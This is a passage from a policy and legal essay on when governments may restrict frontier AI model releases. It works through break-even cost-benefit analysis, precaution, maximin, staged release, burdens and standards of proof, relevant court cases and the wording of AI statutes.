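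The probability must cover only harm that the restriction would prevent. The chain already accounts for harm that would have happened anyway with other tools. If the attackers could also steal the restricted model half the time, the restriction would prevent only half of the remaining harm. The reviewer should then halve the 0.675% or, equivalently, double the break-even probability to 2%.

### What the rule leaves out

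The expected-value rule treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as equal to a certain loss of $100 million. Most people don't think this way about large losses. In Sunstein's example, most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, even though the gamble loses slightly less on average. People buy insurance for the same reason. A government could reasonably pay somewhat more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, especially one from which a community could not recover.

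The rule also doesn't account for whether anyone can reverse the decision. Because nobody can recall published weights, a reviewer should demand more evidence before allowing their release. Delay can have irreversible effects too, for example if a patient dies in an attack the model would have helped prevent.

The reviewer also may not know the odds. In a later essay, *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein shows that break-even analysis can still work if the reviewer knows the range of possible outcomes. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it even without knowing which figure is more likely. But if the possible harm from a technology runs from zero to $900 billion, the possible benefits cover the same range, and nobody can assign probabilities, the method doesn't help.

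*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can even list all the relevant events for frontier AI. It recommends inventing detailed disaster scenarios first and then estimating losses and probabilities for each. This would help identify routes to harm that a chain misses, although a vivid scenario can make an unlikely event seem probable.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with this much uncertainty. It mentions robust decision making, which climate planners use, as one alternative. Planners test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably in most of them, rather than best on a single forecast. The paper says such methods remain largely untested for frontier AI. They also still require judgment, because someone has to choose which futures to include.

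Finally, the rule adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. A release could produce $100 million in benefits for software companies and their customers while placing most of the risk on hospital patients. The total benefits might outweigh the expected harm, but the patients could fairly object that they were bearing a risk for other people's benefit. Requiring the developer to pay for some of the harm would partly answer that objection. A reviewer should at least report who gains and who is at risk.

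### Precaution and the worst case

The precautionary principle is the best-known alternative to weighing costs against probabilities. Its weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The break-even rule is consistent with this, since a reviewer can restrict a model even when the probability of harm is 1%.

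Sunstein thinks the weak form is sensible and almost too obvious to dispute. He suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify warning the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, goes further. It calls for precautions even when cause and effect are not fully established, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Sunstein reads the strong form of the precautionary principle as requiring regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment that meets a minimal level of scientific plausibility, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive.

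Sunstein objects that this principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, which also kills people. A ban on genetically modified crops could deprive poor countries of cheaper and healthier food. Blocking a model also creates a possible risk, as we saw with hospital software. He thinks people miss the contradiction because they look at only some risks. They notice a new danger more than a lost benefit, and they tend to assume life was safe before the new technology arrived.

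In reply, *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs 2011) defends the strong form as a way to shift the burden of proving safety to firms, which then know that they must research their products' risks. If only the developer has to prove anything, and the required proof is achievable, the principle no longer forbids every option. But this treats the risks of release and the risks of withholding differently, and that difference needs a justification. One good justification is that the developer knows most about the model and profits from selling it. This supports making the developer produce evidence, but it doesn't justify ignoring the harm of withholding the model from hospitals that need it.

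Another way to avoid the contradiction is to compare the worst cases on both sides. Under the maximin rule, a person who can't assign probabilities chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you don't know the odds, it makes sense to choose B.

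Gardiner would use maximin only under three conditions, which he takes from the philosopher John Rawls: there are no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the gains she gives up, and the worst outcome of the rejected option is unacceptable. He adds that the threat must be realistic. Lawfare has published an argument that AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for this approach.

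In his later essay, Sunstein defends maximin against economists' long-standing objection that it makes sense only for people with an infinite fear of risk. He replies that the objection assumes we know the odds, and we don't. But he doubts that the second condition often holds. Eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean losing enormous gains in health, safety and wealth. A society that spent heavily to remove every uncertain catastrophe might also have nothing left for more ordinary dangers, including some that were 90% likely. He adds that nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which earlier writers used to illustrate maximin, now look badly out of date as examples.

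He still concludes that strong precautions against a real catastrophe with unknown odds can be reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He is willing to accept that we may end up taking too many precautions.

Maximin is therefore more convincing for some release decisions than for others. If testers find that a new model might help someone start a pandemic, and nobody can estimate the odds, a 30-day delay comes close to meeting Gardiner's conditions. The possible loss is unacceptable, and customers lose only a month's use of a product they didn't have before. An indefinite ban on the same model doesn't meet the conditions, because the lost benefits keep growing. The hospital example doesn't meet them either, because the reviewer has at least rough bounds on the probability and should use those bounds.

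### Very small probabilities

A developer may argue that a catastrophe is so unlikely that the reviewer can ignore it. Toby Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why a reviewer should be suspicious of very low estimates. An expert who calculates a probability of one in a billion has really calculated the probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. Nobody can guarantee that. The full probability is

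*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*)

where *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound. The first term is the expert's estimate multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose an expert argues that the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw. Suppose also that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The total chance of catastrophe is then about one in a million. That is about 1,000 times the expert's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the expert made a mistake.

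Before an American particle collider started running, physicists calculated that the risk of it producing matter that would destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was wrong somewhere. The collider ran for five years before two other researchers noticed a gap. The physicists had relied partly on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions, but people could only ever observe an Earth that had survived. The two researchers repaired the argument and still found the risk to be tiny. Arguments about how criminals will use a model are likely to be much less reliable than arguments in physics.

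The correction matters far less when the original estimate is higher. If the hospital chain has a 5% chance of being badly wrong, and the probability of an attack is 2% in that case, the total rises only from 0.675% to about 0.74%. Doubt about an argument also doesn't always make the event more likely. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob, who has bought a lottery ticket. We may have misunderstood how the lottery works, and someone may have fixed it, but we have no reason to think it was fixed for Bob. A developer's safety argument is usually different, because an attack becomes more likely if the safeguards are weaker than the developer believes.

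A developer can reduce the problem with a second, independent argument. If the developer argues that the model can't design a dangerous virus, and also that monitoring would catch anyone who tried, both arguments have to fail before the harm can occur. But if both assume that users will work through the developer's own website, they aren't independent, and both may fail when a user finds another way in.

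When a possible loss is very large and low estimates of its probability are in doubt, blocking almost any model seems justified. Suppose a government values each life at $10 million. The deaths of all eight billion people would then be a loss of $80 quadrillion. If blocking a model costs $100 million, blocking it is worthwhile whenever the chance that it would kill everyone is above about one in 800 million. No developer can show that the risk from a capable model is that low, so every capable model would fail the review.

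The philosopher Huw Price defends part of this reasoning in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), arguing that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can ignore it. This seems right, since a one in 10,000 chance of a pandemic is worth discussing even though the same chance of a website going down is not. But it doesn't follow that imagining a catastrophe should be enough to stop a product.

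Ord and colleagues considered a similar objection, that their method might forbid someone from dropping a pencil. They reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two tiny risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils, but it depends on there being no plausible way to cause the harm, so it is less reassuring about an AI model that knows a lot about viruses.

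A reviewer deciding whether to allow a release should ask what blocking that particular model would prevent. If a similar model is already on sale, blocking another may barely reduce the risk of catastrophe. The blocked model might also have helped scientists stop a pandemic, and a reviewer who counts remote risks of disaster must count remote benefits like this too. Usually nobody can say which tiny probability is larger. A reviewer should therefore give weight to a forecast of catastrophe only if someone can describe the steps that lead to it, offer some evidence for each, and explain how the restriction would interrupt them. This rule could miss a disaster that nobody has thought of, but blocking every model to guard against one would mean giving up very large benefits.

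### When waiting is worth the cost

A reviewer can also use the break-even rule to work out how long a test is worth waiting for. Suppose that in the hospital example the reviewer can still compare the model with other public models. It is equally likely that they all give attackers the same help, which would lower the last link to zero, or that none does, which would raise it from 0.5 to 1.

Without the test, the reviewer should release the model, since 0.675% is below the break-even probability of 1%. If the test shows that other models give the same help, the reviewer will still release the model. If the test shows that they don't, the probability rises to 1.35% and the reviewer should restrict the model, because restriction costs $100 million but avoids an expected loss of $135 million. The test has a 50% chance of saving $35 million, so it is worth $17.5 million.

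If keeping the model off the market costs $100 million a year, a 30-day delay costs about $8 million, and waiting for the test is worthwhile. A delay of more than about 64 days would cost more than the test is worth. This calculation assigns no value to preventing attacks during the delay, because the attackers may strike later.

By the same calculation, another test to confirm the model's capability would be worth nothing, because the total would stay below 1% whatever the result.

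Federal guidance to US agencies, in effect until 2023, also advised them to consider deferring a decision when the uncertainty comes from a lack of data, in a passage quoted in Sunstein's essay. The guidance warned that delay has costs too. Officials may not know enough to calculate those costs, but they can usually tell whether a test could change their minds.

### Releasing a model in stages

A reviewer can sometimes choose a staged release instead of blocking a model or releasing it to everyone. When a hosted model is released in stages, as in the GPT-5.6 preview, some customers get the benefits immediately, and the developer can still limit the loss from an attack.

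Suppose monitoring the hosted model would limit the expected loss from a successful attack to $2 billion instead of $10 billion. If a complete block still costs $100 million, the break-even probability for blocking rises from 1% to 5%. Both 0.675% and 1.35% are well below that, so the reviewer can approve a monitored release without deciding how good the hospital's defences are. I think this is the strongest argument for staged access, because the decision depends less on the link that can't be tested.

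With open weights, a capable attacker can remove the safeguards, so the second link in the chain rises from 0.5 to 1 and the total from 0.675% to 1.35%. The loss is still $10 billion and the break-even probability is still 1%, so the same model could be acceptable as a hosted service but too dangerous to publish. Publication has larger benefits in some cases, because users can keep sensitive data on their own computers and do defensive work that hosted models refuse. Commey also notes that removable safeguards can still deter casual misuse. A reviewer should include these effects in the calculation.

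A developer can still release a model in stages before full publication, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot offered hosted access to its Kimi K3 model eleven days before publishing the weights. Hosting a model first may reveal dangerous capabilities while the developer can still cancel publication, though eleven days is a short time to learn much. Hosting reveals less about what people will do after they modify the model.

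The other purpose of staging is to give defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a laboratory that can release its newest model to everyone at once or to defenders first, leaving attackers one generation behind. Its simulation suggests the outcome depends more on the gap between the two sides' models than on how capable the models are. When both sides always have the same model, moving from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34, but defenders' overall welfare changes little. The inputs came from a panel of language models used in place of experts, so these figures are weak evidence about real attacks.

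A head start helps only if defenders finish their repairs in time. In Commey's model, the probability that a defender deploys protection before attackers find a substitute and before public release is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

where *μ* is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, *λ* is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *τ* is the length of the head start in years. With his illustrative rates of 2.5 and 0.95 per year, a head start of 13 days, as long as the GPT-5.6 preview, succeeds about 8% of the time. Thirty days gives 18%, and a full year gives 70%. If attackers find substitutes much faster than defenders can make repairs, even an unlimited head start will usually fail.

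The calculation shows why a fixed number of days is a poor measure of whether a preview has worked, although nobody has measured the real rates and some security teams can repair a flaw in days. Commey recommends tying wider release to what defenders have completed, such as tested repairs and protected systems. A reviewer would also need to set a final date, because otherwise one slow hospital could delay the release for everyone.

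## Who must prove what, and how strongly

A reviewer can apply the break-even rule once it has settled on a probability. But the developer and the government will often disagree about the probability, and neither can prove its figure. The outcome then depends on which side has the burden of proof and what standard it must meet.

The burden of proof is the duty to establish a point, and the side that bears it loses if the evidence is too weak. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence has to be. In most American civil cases, the plaintiff bears the burden and the standard is "more likely than not", or a probability just over 50%. In a criminal case, the prosecutor bears the burden and has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard. A legislature can set the burden and the standard separately. For example, it could make developers prove that their models are safe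 but accept fairly weak evidence of it.

In the hospital example, the break-even probability was 1%. Suppose that after every available test, the reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that the true probability of an attack is below 1% and a 40% chance that it is above, and that the standard is "clear and convincing evidence", an American standard between the other two, which we can treat as 75%. The developer can't prove that the risk is low enough, and the government can't prove that it is too high. So with the same evidence, the model stays off the market if the developer has the burden of proof and goes on sale if the government has it.

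Under the "more likely than not" standard, the model would go on sale no matter which side had the burden of proof, because 60% is enough for the developer and 40% is not enough for the government. The burden therefore matters more as the standard rises. The parties to a dispute over a testable claim can gather evidence until one of them meets the standard. They can't do this with an unverifiable prediction, so the side with the burden usually loses.

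Someone also has to decide what must be proved. If the government had to show that an attack will probably happen, it would lose the hospital case, since even the higher estimate was only 1.35%. If it only had to show that release creates a serious risk of an attack, it might win.

### Proving safety or proving danger

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective, normally with trials on patients. The FDA can refuse approval because the data are inadequate, without showing that the drug would hurt anyone. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide because she thought the company's safety data were poor. She did not know that it caused birth defects, and the law did not require her to prove that the drug was harmful. Thalidomide injured thousands of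 babies in countries that had allowed its sale, but comparatively few in the United States.

The best argument for making AI developers prove their models are safe is that developers control the evidence. If the government has to prove danger, a developer that runs few tests leaves officials with little evidence to use against it. If the developer has to prove safety, an untested model stays off the market, so the developer has a reason to pay for the tests.

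The reply is that a drug company can produce the proof. A drug's side effects occur in the patients who take it, so a trial with a few thousand people will reveal the common ones. The developer of a highly capable AI model can't produce such proof, because the harm depends on what strangers do with the model after release. Such models would therefore fail the test and reach the market only when officials chose to overlook the failure. That would give officials a great deal of room to favour companies they like.

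Requiring the government to prove danger instead protects developers from this. It also makes officials specify the harm they fear, which a developer can answer much more easily than a general suspicion. But officials may lose because the developer withheld the evidence, or they may act too late. McGarity's *MTBE* describes a petrol additive that the oil industry adopted in the 1980s and 1990s to replace lead. It was cheap and reduced smog, but by the end of the 1990s it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater across the country. McGarity identifies five points at which Congress or the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could have prevented the crisis or greatly reduced it. If the industry had been required to prove beforehand that the additive would not pollute groundwater, it might never have used it, although drivers would also have waited longer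 for cleaner fuel.

A law can divide the burden of proof by requiring the developer to produce evidence and the government to make a persuasive case. The *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, comes close to this. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside verifier and give it access to their records, staff and systems. The verifier would report to the government at least every six months. But if the commerce secretary issued an emergency order against a model and the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence supports the order", though the bill does not define adequate evidence.

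California's law also relies on disclosure. Singer and colleagues say it aims to ease an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait.

Dividing the burden of proof seems the best of these designs, because neither side has to do anything it can't. If a developer refuses to hand over its test results, the reviewer can reasonably assume the results are bad and block the release until the developer provides them.

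### Four cases on unproven harm

For decades, courts have dealt with unproven harms from pollution, chemicals and drugs. The cases below each depended on the wording of a particular law, so none is binding on AI, but they show how much evidence judges have expected.

In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., interpreted a law that let the EPA restrict fuel additives that "will endanger" public health. The EPA had ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in steps over five years. The companies argued that the agency first had to prove actual harm. This was hard because people also took in lead from food and old paint, and nobody can tell where lead in the blood came from. The court sided with the EPA, five to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that a hurricane can endanger a town even if the town escapes unharmed. He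 agreed with the EPA that "will endanger" meant a significant risk of harm, so officials could act before anyone had proved an injury.

The EPA had better evidence than a reviewer of an AI model usually will. The companies hardly disputed that lead is toxic in high concentrations, that people can absorb it from the air, or that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. They disputed how much of that lead people absorbed and whether it harmed them. *Ethyl* therefore supports acting on incomplete evidence about a known poison, but it gives weaker support for acting against a kind of harm that has never happened.

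Before the EPA could ban an additive outright, the law also required it to find that the likely replacement would not be just as dangerous. The MTBE case shows why this is sensible. An AI law could similarly require officials to consider what users would switch to before blocking a hosted model.

In *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, had to decide whether officials could act at all, as in *Ethyl*, and also how far they could go. Reserve dumped about 67,000 tons of waste rock containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior each day, and the lake supplied drinking water to the city of Duluth. Workers who breathe asbestos dust have higher rates of cancer, but nobody knew whether drinking the fibres was harmful. The trial judge noted in *United States v. Reserve Mining Company* that asbestos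 diseases do not increase significantly until 15 to 20 years after exposure begins. Waiting for proof would have meant many more years of exposure, and he ordered Reserve to stop at once, which would have closed the plant.

The appeals judges agreed that Reserve had to stop polluting, even though they could not say that harm was more likely than not. They thought an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" was enough to order a cleanup, but not to immediately close a plant with more than 3,000 workers when the company was offering to spend $243 million on ending the pollution. They gave Reserve a reasonable time to move its waste to land. The evidence about breathing the fibres was stronger than the evidence about drinking them, so they told Reserve to start reducing its dust straight away.

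The same evidence can meet one standard and fail another. Dr Brown, one of the medical experts, testified that as a scientist he could not draw a conclusion either way about the water, but as a doctor he thought the fibres should not be in it.

The drawback of the milder order was delay. According to the Minnesota Historical Society's *United States of America v. Reserve Mining Company*, appeals kept the case going until 1980. If a reviewer gave an AI developer "a reasonable time" to act but set no deadline, the model could be obsolete before the developer had done anything.

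The U.S. Supreme Court demanded more from officials in 1980, in a case about benzene, a chemical in petrol and many industrial products. Studies had linked high exposures to leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, although it had little evidence about the risk at 10. Its policy was to assume that no level of exposure to a cancer-causing chemical is safe without clear proof, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. Justice John Paul Stevens observed that this policy let OSHA lower the limit without any evidence of leukaemia at 10 parts per million, because nobody had shown that there was no risk.

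In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, five justices struck down OSHA's new limit. Four of them agreed that OSHA first had to find a significant risk and could not instead make industry prove that a level was safe. Only three of those four endorsed the well-known rule that OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, though it did not need "anything approaching scientific certainty". Marshall wrote for the four dissenters that Stevens's plurality opinion ignored the plain meaning of the law.

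The benzene ruling involves both the size of a risk and the agency's confidence in that estimate. Stevens suggested that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, while a one in 1,000 chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might be. An agency has to be more than 50% confident that the risk is large enough to be significant. In the hospital example, where the reviewer is 40% confident that the probability is above 1%, the government would lose if "significant" meant 1%, but might well win if it meant 0.1%.

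Winters (2013), in *False Certainty*, objects to courts making agencies quantify risk. She argues that the numbers look objective but come from a messy, subjective process and can hide political choices. Forcing agencies to produce them may also defeat laws meant to be precautionary. This is a serious problem for AI, because nobody can measure how confident a reviewer should be about the hospital's attackers. A court could reduce the problem by asking officials to set out each step of the forecast and the evidence for it, and by accepting a range where officials cannot honestly give an exact figure.

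The EU's Court of First Instance set a lower bar in 2002. EU governments had withdrawn permission for an antibiotic that Pfizer sold as an animal feed additive, because they feared that bacteria in the animals would develop resistance that would spread to people. The judges held that officials did not need "conclusive scientific evidence" but could not act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", as quoted in *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the court's case law. The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment agency.

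A forecast that an AI model will help criminals attack hospitals would probably pass the Pfizer test if officials had measured the model's hacking ability and found a working jailbreak, but a claim that some capable model might someday do something terrible would not pass.

### The wording in AI laws

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission tell a developer to reduce a systemic risk if the Commission's evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. A systemic risk is, roughly, a danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under this wording, officials need some evidence of the risk but not proof. This standard is probably a little stricter than the Pfizer test.

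The phrase "substantiated concern" applies only to orders to reduce a risk. A separate line of the same article lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", without mentioning substantiated concern. On a literal reading, officials need less evidence for the harsher measures. Judges probably wouldn't accept that reading, because EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, but the drafters could have prevented the problem by repeating the phrase.

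New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on what people gain by taking it, so this wording fits the break-even rule well. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, which relies on disclosure, and that appear to have removed the prohibition.

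The FRONTIER Act would allow an emergency order against a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Act's definitions weaken this standard, which at first seems the strictest of all. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several listed ways. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending", even if the harm itself is further off. A model already on sale that might help someone attack a hospital next year arguably presents a risk now.

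A judge might instead give "imminent" its everyday meaning and ask whether the attack is about to happen. The Eighth Circuit used the word in roughly that way when it let Reserve's plant stay open. Few forecasts about AI would meet that test. Congress should say which meaning it wants, because officials will tend to choose the looser one. An American hazardous-waste law uses the similar phrase "imminent and substantial endangerment". Trilling (1981) counted 61 federal lawsuits under that law, and 59 of them alleged such an endangerment.

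The table puts these phrases in rough order, from least to most demanding, and applies each to the hospital forecast of 0.675%.

| Wording | What officials would have to show | Is the hospital forecast enough? |
|---|---|---|
| "Cannot rule out" | That tests have not excluded the harm | Yes, and so is almost any other forecast |
| More than "purely hypothetical" (Pfizer) | A scientific assessment that goes beyond conjecture | Yes, if tests support the early links |
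| "Will endanger" (*Ethyl*) | A significant risk, even if nobody has proved an injury | Possibly |
| "Serious and substantiated concern" (Article 93) | An evaluation that gives specific grounds for concern | Possibly |
| "Unreasonable risk" (the original RAISE Act) | A risk too large for the benefits | Yes if restriction costs $10 million, no if it costs $100 million |
| "Significant risk", more likely than not (benzene) | More than 50% confidence that the risk is significant | Depends on how large a risk must be to count as significant |
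| "Imminent catastrophic risk" (FRONTIER Act) | A present or impending risk of mass harm | Yes on the literal reading, no on the everyday one |

### Why "cannot rule out" suits a company better than a state

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. That was a sensible thing for a company to say, because a company doesn't need to prove anything before delaying its own launch. OpenAI was deciding how carefully to handle its own product, and it would bear most of the consequences of being too careful. It also knew more about Astra than anyone else and could change its mind as soon as new results came in.

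When a government refuses a release, someone else bears the loss and is entitled to reasons. "We cannot rule out harm" is a poor reason because, like full precaution, it would let officials refuse any capable model. OSHA's policy on benzene had the same problem, because it treated the lack of proof of safety as evidence of danger.

Governments would also get less information if they used the phrase this way. OpenAI volunteered its doubt about Astra. If officials treated such a statement as enough to justify a ban, the next company would have a strong incentive to withhold its doubts or avoid the tests that might raise them.

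If a developer says it can't rule out a dangerous capability, a reviewer can still reasonably take milder steps, such as asking for the test results and running another test of its own. A short delay while that test runs may also be reasonable.

### Matching the evidence to the restriction

Under a graduated standard, officials need more evidence for harsher and longer restrictions. American criminal law works this way. A police officer can stop someone briefly on reasonable suspicion but needs probable cause to arrest him, and a jury can convict him only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. Police could hardly investigate anything if they needed that much proof for a brief stop, and many innocent people would go to prison if juries could convict on suspicion.

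The Eighth Circuit judges similarly ordered a clean-up on evidence they thought too weak to justify immediate closure. The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary issue a short provisional order based on a preliminary determination, but would require a full written finding for a longer one.

The lower cost of a short restriction doesn't by itself justify the lower standard, because a short delay also prevents less harm than a long one. In the hospital example, a two-week delay costs about $3.8 million. If attacks are equally likely at any time of the year, the delay avoids an expected loss of about $2.6 million, and less if the attackers wait. The delay is therefore worth its cost only if someone uses the two weeks to learn or repair something. In the same example, the comparison with other public models was worth $17.5 million, well over the cost of waiting for it.

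To delay a release by two weeks, officials should need a specific account of how the harm would occur, some evidence for at least one step, and a test or repair that someone can finish in that time. A credible report of a jailbreak would usually be enough. Officials shouldn't need to show that the harm is probable, because the purpose of the delay is to find out more. If they want another two weeks, they should need stronger evidence than they had the first time, so that they can't turn a brief delay into a ban by renewing it.

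An access limit that lasts for months, such as an order to sell a hosted model only to vetted security teams, should require more evidence. Article 93's "serious and substantiated concern" seems about right. Officials should have tested the capability themselves or checked the developer's tests, and compared the model with others on sale. They should also be able to explain why the people they exclude are more likely to cause the harm than the people they admit. The standard shouldn't require them to prove what attackers will do, because they can't. Some customers can still use the model, so a mistake does less harm than it would under a complete ban.

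A recall with no end date should require the strongest evidence, because people have come to depend on the product. Officials should have to show that a significant risk is more likely than not, and that a narrower order would not deal with it. The Fable 5 order would fail this test on the public evidence, although the same evidence would have supported a two-week pause while CAISI compared the model with others.

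Officials should have to meet the standard of evidence for the order they sign, however soon they withdraw it. The Fable 5 order lasted only 18 days, but the letter applied "until further notice", and nobody at Anthropic could know on 12 June that it would end on the 30th. Officials should therefore have needed more evidence than a short delay requires.

The main objection to a graduated standard is that a catastrophe could happen before officials have enough evidence to stop it. Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights on Friday, and on Wednesday a laboratory reports that the model may be able to help someone design a dangerous virus. The report is enough to justify a two-week delay, but two weeks of testing don't settle whether the model can do this. The delay ends and the developer publishes the weights, which nobody can recall. Officials might get the evidence they needed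 for a longer ban only once there is an outbreak.

Officials could avoid part of this problem by choosing a narrower restriction, such as forbidding publication of the weights but letting the developer sell hosted access. This is milder than a complete ban, so it requires less evidence. They could also accept weaker evidence when the possible harm is much worse. Judge Wright, in a passage the Eighth Circuit judges quoted, said that risk and harm have "a reciprocal relationship", so that a small chance of a terrible harm can be as serious as a large chance of a moderate one. This seems right for a virus that could start a pandemic, especially when the release is irreversible. But it also gives officials a reason to describe every danger as a catastrophe, so they should still have to meet the Pfizer test, with some evidence for the steps that lead to the harm.

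Even with these changes, the standard would fail if a model caused a disaster within hours of release and no test had given any warning. Any rule that requires evidence can fail this way. A government could prevent such failures only by taking the power to block models without evidence, and it would then block many harmless models for each dangerous one.

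## How far courts should defer to official predictions

A standard of evidence restrains officials only if somebody checks whether they met it. In the United States, a judge usually does this. She knows much less about hacking than the NSA does and may not see the case until months after the decision, so she has to decide how far to rely on the officials' view. Deference means accepting their judgment as reasonable even if she might have judged otherwise. In the hospital example, a judge who would put the probability of an attack at 0.5% could still uphold a restriction based on the officials' estimate of 1.35%, if they had reached that estimate sensibly.

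### Law, facts, forecasts and values

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. That phrase covers several judgments that American courts don't normally treat alike.

| Kind of judgment | Example from the June order | What a court normally does |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Using a model over the internet counts as an export | Decides for itself |
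| Present fact | The jailbreak works | Asks whether the evidence supports the finding |
| Forecast | A hostile service will get access and use it | Asks whether the prediction is reasonable and explained |
| Value choice | The risk is bad enough to justify cutting off customers | Leaves it to officials, within the limits Congress set |

Officials who want to avoid scrutiny have a reason to present a value choice as a forecast. If they call a model "too dangerous to release", they may mean that an attack has a 1.35% chance of happening, or that a 1.35% chance is too high. Expertise in computer security helps with the first judgment but not much with the second. A judge should therefore separate the two before deciding how far to defer to either.

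On legal questions, courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, under a 1984 case called *Chevron*. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still use an agency's reading as guidance, especially if the agency has held it consistently for years. That emphasis on consistency would hurt the government in a dispute like the one in June, since BIS had advised three times that using software remotely was not an export. But courts may still defer to an agency's reading of its own regulations when these are truly unclear, and much of export law consists of regulations.

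In *Loper Bright*, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that governs most federal agencies, still requires courts to defer to agencies on facts, forecasts and policy. Congress can also leave a choice to officials by using a word like "appropriate" in a statute.

Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, recommends that judges first decide, without deference, whether the agency had the power to act, and only then ask whether it used that power reasonably. He wants them to be very lenient on the second question. He worries that judges who combine the questions will go back to deferring to agencies on the law without noticing. This could easily happen in an AI case, because a judge impressed by evidence of a model's hacking skills may forget to ask whether Congress gave anyone the power to restrict the model.

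### Reasonable and reasonably explained

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), was about a forecast. The Reagan administration had cancelled a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers planned to use mostly detachable automatic belts, and the road safety agency predicted that so many people would detach them that the rule might do little good.

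All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered simply requiring airbags. Five of them also faulted its prediction about the belts. A driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, but a detachable automatic belt protects him until he detaches it, so a driver who does nothing stays protected. The agency had not dealt with this difference. The majority accepted that the data often won't settle a question and that officials then have to use their judgment. But officials have to explain how they got from the evidence to the decision, and citing "substantial uncertainty" is not enough.

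Earlier the same month, the Court had decided *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the case that government lawyers prefer to cite. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment. Nobody could check this because no permanent site existed. The Commission admitted that the assumption was uncertain, but it set out its evidence that engineers could find and seal a suitable site. It also noted that it had deliberately overestimated other releases, including the gases escaping from spent fuel before burial, and that these overestimates might offset a leak.

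Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for a unanimous Court, gave three reasons for upholding the assumption. First, it had a limited purpose, because the boards used it only to license individual reactors while the Commission studied waste disposal separately. Second, the overestimates elsewhere reduced the harm if the assumption was wrong. Third, the Commission was making predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

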